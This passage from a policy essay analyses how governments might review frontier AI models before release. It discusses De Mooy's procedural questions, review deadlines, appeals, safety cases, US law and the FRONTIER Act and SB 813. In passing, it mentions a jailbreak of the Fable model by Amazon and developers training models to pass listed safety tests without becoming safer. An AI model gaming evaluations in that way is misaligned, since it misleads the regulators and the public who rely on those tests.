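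The public may lose from this, since the developer does less safety work. But the regulator can raise the bar when it publishes the guidance. With σ at 5, an average bar of about 63 brings effort back to 74, the same as under the vague standard, and the developer's expected cost is about 76, down from 86 under that standard.

The usual objection is that a clearer target is easier to game. Suppose a developer can meet a third of the published requirements by training its model to do well on the listed tests, without making it any safer. Only 40 of its 60 units of effort reduce risk. If the regulator raises the bar to 63, the developer's effort rises to 74 units, of which only about 49 reduce risk. Nobody knows what share of the requirements developers could meet this way for frontier models.

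A regulator can limit its discretion by publishing the dangers it tests for and the kind of evidence it wants, while keeping the exact questions secret and changing them between reviews. Driving tests work similarly, since learners know they will have to park but not on which street. Developers game vague standards too, by spending money on whatever they think will impress reviewers.

### De Mooy's five questions

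De Mooy accepts that a government may reasonably review dangerous models before release. To judge whether the American process is a fair one, she proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer:

1. What makes a model subject to review?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
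4. What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
5. What will the government tell the public, and when?

A government could answer all five without saying how much risk is acceptable.

De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether officials will review the model. A published trigger lets a company allow time for the review in its schedule, though it doesn't help the company predict the result. The easiest trigger to publish is an amount of computation, but a developer can plan a run that stays just below it, and further training can add dangerous abilities using little extra computation. De Mooy would therefore use this threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities, checks for important changes after training and attention to how the developer releases the model. This would catch more of the dangerous models,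 but each extra factor returns some discretion to officials.

The third question is which organisations get a model early as "trusted partners". In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for these partners based on what an organisation does. A hypothetical criterion might cover any water company that serves more than 100,000 people and has staff who can fix software vulnerabilities quickly. A utility could then check whether it qualified. But the criteria might exclude useful organisations that nobody thought of, and officials could still favour some organisations over others if more qualified than the developer could serve.

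The Federation's other proposal is to use federally funded research centres as outside assessors, modelled on the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud services. Under this proposal, a developer could get an excellent assessment and still not know when the review would end or how to appeal. De Mooy covers deadlines and appeals but says much less about who has the expertise to test a model.

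The two designs would work well together, except that they would have to share the available time. The Federation accepts that an outside assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable. If an assessor needed 10 of the 30 days in the American review, officials would have 20 left to read the results, ask questions and decide.

### A review that ends in release

De Mooy's answer to the second question is a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials name a legal power to stop it and explain why they are using it. She would also limit officials to a closed list of decisions:

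- The release can go ahead.
- The release can go ahead with conditions.
- The developer can deploy the model in a limited way.
- The release must wait for a fixed period while officials get more evidence.
- Officials restrict the model under a legal authority that they identify.

A closed list of possible answers rules out the one developers may fear most, an indefinite "not yet". Officials would still have discretion because they could attach almost any condition to an approval. For example, they might require a model to refuse all questions about computer security, which for some customers would be as bad as blocking its release. Requiring each condition to address a danger that officials have described in writing would help limit this discretion.

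Release by default is harder to defend. Suppose testers discover on the last day of a 30-day review that a model may be able to break into hospital networks. They think the finding has a 10% chance of being correct, and if it is, releasing the model would cause $1 billion of damage. Checking would take two weeks and cost the developer $25 million in lost sales. (These numbers are invented.) The expected damage from immediate release is $100 million, so waiting is better, but a strict default would let the developer release the model the next morning.

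The two-week delay on De Mooy's list could solve this only if a law gave officials the power to order it, and the voluntary American review doesn't give them that power. The safety of release by default therefore depends on the emergency power that accompanies it.

The deadline will also change how officials and developers behave. Officials who fear a late discovery may refuse to start the clock until they consider an application complete. A developer with an awkward test result may hold it back until the final week. A regime could discourage both by stopping the clock only for information the developer should already have provided, and by allowing one 14-day extension, for which a named senior official must describe the new evidence. If one review in ten needed the extension, the average review would take 31.4 days instead of 30.

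A deadline can lead to worse decisions even without a default. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the analysis, but hurried reviewers could plausibly miss things.

The best default probably depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. A regime could allow a hosted model to be released if the review deadline passes without a decision, since the developer can still withdraw it, but require a decision before anyone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

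### Reasons, appeals and precedents

Under De Mooy's fourth question, a restricted developer would get a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard that officials applied, with only narrow omissions for national security. The developer would also learn what it had to do to get the restriction lifted.

Requiring officials to give written reasons for a refusal is most useful to developers that plan to apply again. The reasons can show which part of the work fell short, so the developer doesn't have to redo everything. But officials can meet the requirement with a sentence like "safeguards against misuse were insufficient", which doesn't tell the developer what to fix. A useful explanation would name the test, give the result and describe a change that would alter the decision. Writing one takes skilled staff time, and it might reveal a weakness if it leaked.

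Giving reasons also lets others check whether the response fits the danger. In War on the Rocks, a critic of the June directive argues that the government had no trusted process for testing its technical case against Fable and choosing a proportionate remedy, even if that case was sound.

An appeal protects a developer from a mistaken or hostile official. De Mooy wants appeals to go to another government authority. But a developer with a finished model will often accept a pointless demand if appealing would delay the release longer than complying would. Appeals would restrain officials more if they took only a week or two, or if the developer could release a limited version in the meantime. A second agency under the same president may also be less independent than it looks.

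Publishing decisions would help companies that weren't involved in the original case, as long as approvals were included. A developer who saw only refusals would learn that the standard is higher than what those applicants met, but not how much higher.

De Mooy asks for less than this, presumably because of the security risks. At minimum, she wants officials to publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and to give prompt public notice of any restriction. A developer could use these figures to estimate its delay, but not to work out what to submit. If officials failed to report, an inspector general or Congress would be notified, and after repeated failures the whole scheme would go back to the legislature.

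### Safe harbours and safety cases

A safe harbour is a defined set of steps that counts as meeting an open-ended standard. A developer that takes the steps no longer has to guess whether it has complied, and one with an unusual model can still argue that it meets the standard in some other way. Working out the steps for a good safe harbour takes about as much research as writing a good rule. Like a rule, a safe harbour can go out of date, and developers may stop at the listed steps even when they know of a danger that the list omits.

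California considered a safe harbour but dropped it. Earlier versions of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), let approved private bodies certify AI models. If someone sued over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under an identified standard is relevant in such a case but doesn't settle it. A developer therefore gets some benefit from an audit but can't know how much until a court decides.

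Safety cases give developers more freedom. The regulator states a goal, such as "this model will not give a beginner serious help with a cyberattack", and the developer must argue that its model meets it. The developer might claim that the model lacks the ability, that its safeguards block such requests or that its staff would notice an attack in time to stop it. Each claim needs its own evidence. Reviewers who reject the argument should be able to point to the claim that failed, which gives the developer a fairly specific reason even if no one has written a detailed rule.

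The developer still doesn't know how strong the evidence has to be, and a weak argument can go unnoticed in a long document. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming a new model is safe because the last one was.

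### Rules that expire

Legislators can also write a fairly precise rule that lapses unless they renew it. The hypothetical testing rule described earlier had to cover 20 releases to be worth writing. With eight releases a year, a version that expired after three years would cover 24 and be just about worth writing, but one that expired after two years would cover only 16.

An expiry date protects developers from obsolete requirements but makes it harder to plan beyond that date. It can fail if legislators renew the rule without reviewing it, or if they are too divided to renew a rule that still works. Expiry is probably more useful for restrictions on a single model, where officials have to show that the danger still exists.

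### What American law already requires

A president can limit officials' discretion without Congress, but can't create a licensing system that way. As De Mooy explains, an executive order can't impose new mandatory rules or penalties unless it enforces powers Congress has already granted. It can tell agencies how to use the powers they have, so President Trump could order the NSA to publish a threshold, meet a deadline and give written reasons. But he or his successor could withdraw that order at any time, and developers probably couldn't sue to enforce it.

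The ordinary legal remedy for an unexplained decision is the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary" if the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible explanation. An agency that changes its policy also normally has to acknowledge the change and give reasons. The June directive looks weak by that test. Just Security calls it a remarkable contrast with the administration's earlier hands-off approach. As part of that approach, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the previous administration's export rule for AI.

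But the test may not apply, because the government cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to War on the Rocks, and that law exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but that is usually harder to show than a failure to explain the decision. A voluntary review is also difficult to challenge, because it may never produce a legal decision for a court to examine.

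Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit the export-control laws best, since they are the actual technology. But a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials. It wouldn't affect ordinary users of a hosted model.

Vagueness is another possible objection, because the Constitution requires the government to give fair notice of what the law forbids. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside penalties against television broadcasters because regulators hadn't warned them that brief swearing or nudity could break the rules. But courts are more tolerant of broad phrases in business regulation, and phrases like "adequate protection" have survived for decades. The objection is also weaker against a refusal than against a fine, because a developer that must get approval before a release finds out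 whether it's allowed before it breaks the law.

As of early December, no court is known to have ruled on whether the Fable directive was lawful. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so a court might decide there is nothing left to rule on. Legion could answer that Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic's separate lawsuit over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label concerns government contracts, so a decision wouldn't settle who can stop a release.

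### Whether a licensing law would be constitutional

If Congress required a licence to release a frontier model, defenders of the law could argue that Congress already requires approval for drugs, aircraft and reactors, and that a model that can break into computers is a dangerous product in the same sense. The law would target what the model can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. Courts have also not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

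The case against relies on the First Amendment's strong presumption against prior restraint, which means stopping expression before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, quotes critics who called the June export controls a prior restraint based on speculative risk. There is some precedent for treating software as expression. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but it left open whether the government could still restrict its export.

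Open-ended criteria make this objection stronger. The Supreme Court has been especially suspicious of licences for expression that officials can refuse for any reason, since they could use that freedom to punish people with unwelcome views. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. In a legal challenge, Sacks's complaint that Anthropic was "woke" would be awkward for the government.

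Informal pressure can count as well. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that pressured book distributors. The commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable ones, and police followed up with visits. A developer could challenge a request to delay a model on similar grounds, but only if releasing the model counts as expression and the developer is willing to sue.

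A licensing law for hosted models with serious hacking abilities would probably be easier to defend than one that covered research papers or published code. Including the limits discussed above would make it easier still. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that the review be short, that a court rule promptly and that the censor justify each ban. Procedural limits may therefore help the government as well as developers, since they could decide whether the law survives a court challenge.

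### The bills in Congress and California's SB 813

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a federal statute, officials will keep stretching export controls and supply-chain labels to cover AI. Congress had several proposals before it in 2026, but none of the three measures below makes release depend on an official's approval.

| Measure | Audits | Power to halt a model | Status in early December 2026 |
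|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed auditors for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | None in the official summary | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yearly audits for large developers, and licensed assessors for the very largest | Commerce Secretary, for "imminent catastrophic risk" | Not enacted, and under revision |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | None | Signed on 9 September, in effect from 1 January 2027 |

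Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would require published safety frameworks and reports on new models, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, at least ten times what Congress provided for 2024. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress* (2026) reports that the transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time as the block, but the official summary gives an expiry date only for the block.

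Obernolte and Trahan later split up the draft. Eleven of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The main safety provisions went into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

That bill requires large developers to register and pay a fee, and then lets them release models without waiting for permission. Licensed assessors would judge whether the very largest developers had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model is worth $20 billion to society and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion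 and the model fails. The standard is still very open because nobody can reliably tell 1% from 3%.

Assessors would have their own reason to comply defensively. An assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. Assessors would therefore be tempted to report every weakness they could think of.

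The bill's halt power combines an open-ended criterion with unusually detailed procedure. The Commerce Secretary could stop or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only on new findings. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to produce the evidence and show that it was adequate.

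If this had been law in June, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, or explain in writing why the danger was too imminent. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. But courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and the Fable controls lasted only 18 days. The Secretary also wouldn't have to publish a provisional order, so other developers might learn nothing from it. The hearing wouldn't be very independent, since the Secretary who issued the order would decide the outcome.

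The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent another improvised export order, but officials might avoid the clause by citing another reason, such as espionage. They might have needed another reason for the earlier order anyway, because Amazon's jailbreak exposed only a few vulnerabilities. The clause would do even less about informal requests like the one OpenAI received, because a request has no legal force.

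The halt power would work well alongside release by default in handling the danger discovered on day 30. The Secretary could issue a provisional order that evening, without notice if necessary, and check the finding over the following weeks. The power would cover the hypothetical hospital example only if officials expected more than $1 billion of property damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so models posing smaller dangers would still be released.

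*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill's July text and might advance it without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Her version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both houses.

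California's SB 813 is already law but will take longer to have any effect. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for recognising independent auditors, after consulting working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must publish those criteria and revise them regularly. Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors to release a model. If many hire one anyway, their audits could gradually show what careful testing looks like, and courts and other governments could then use that to decide what "reasonable" means.
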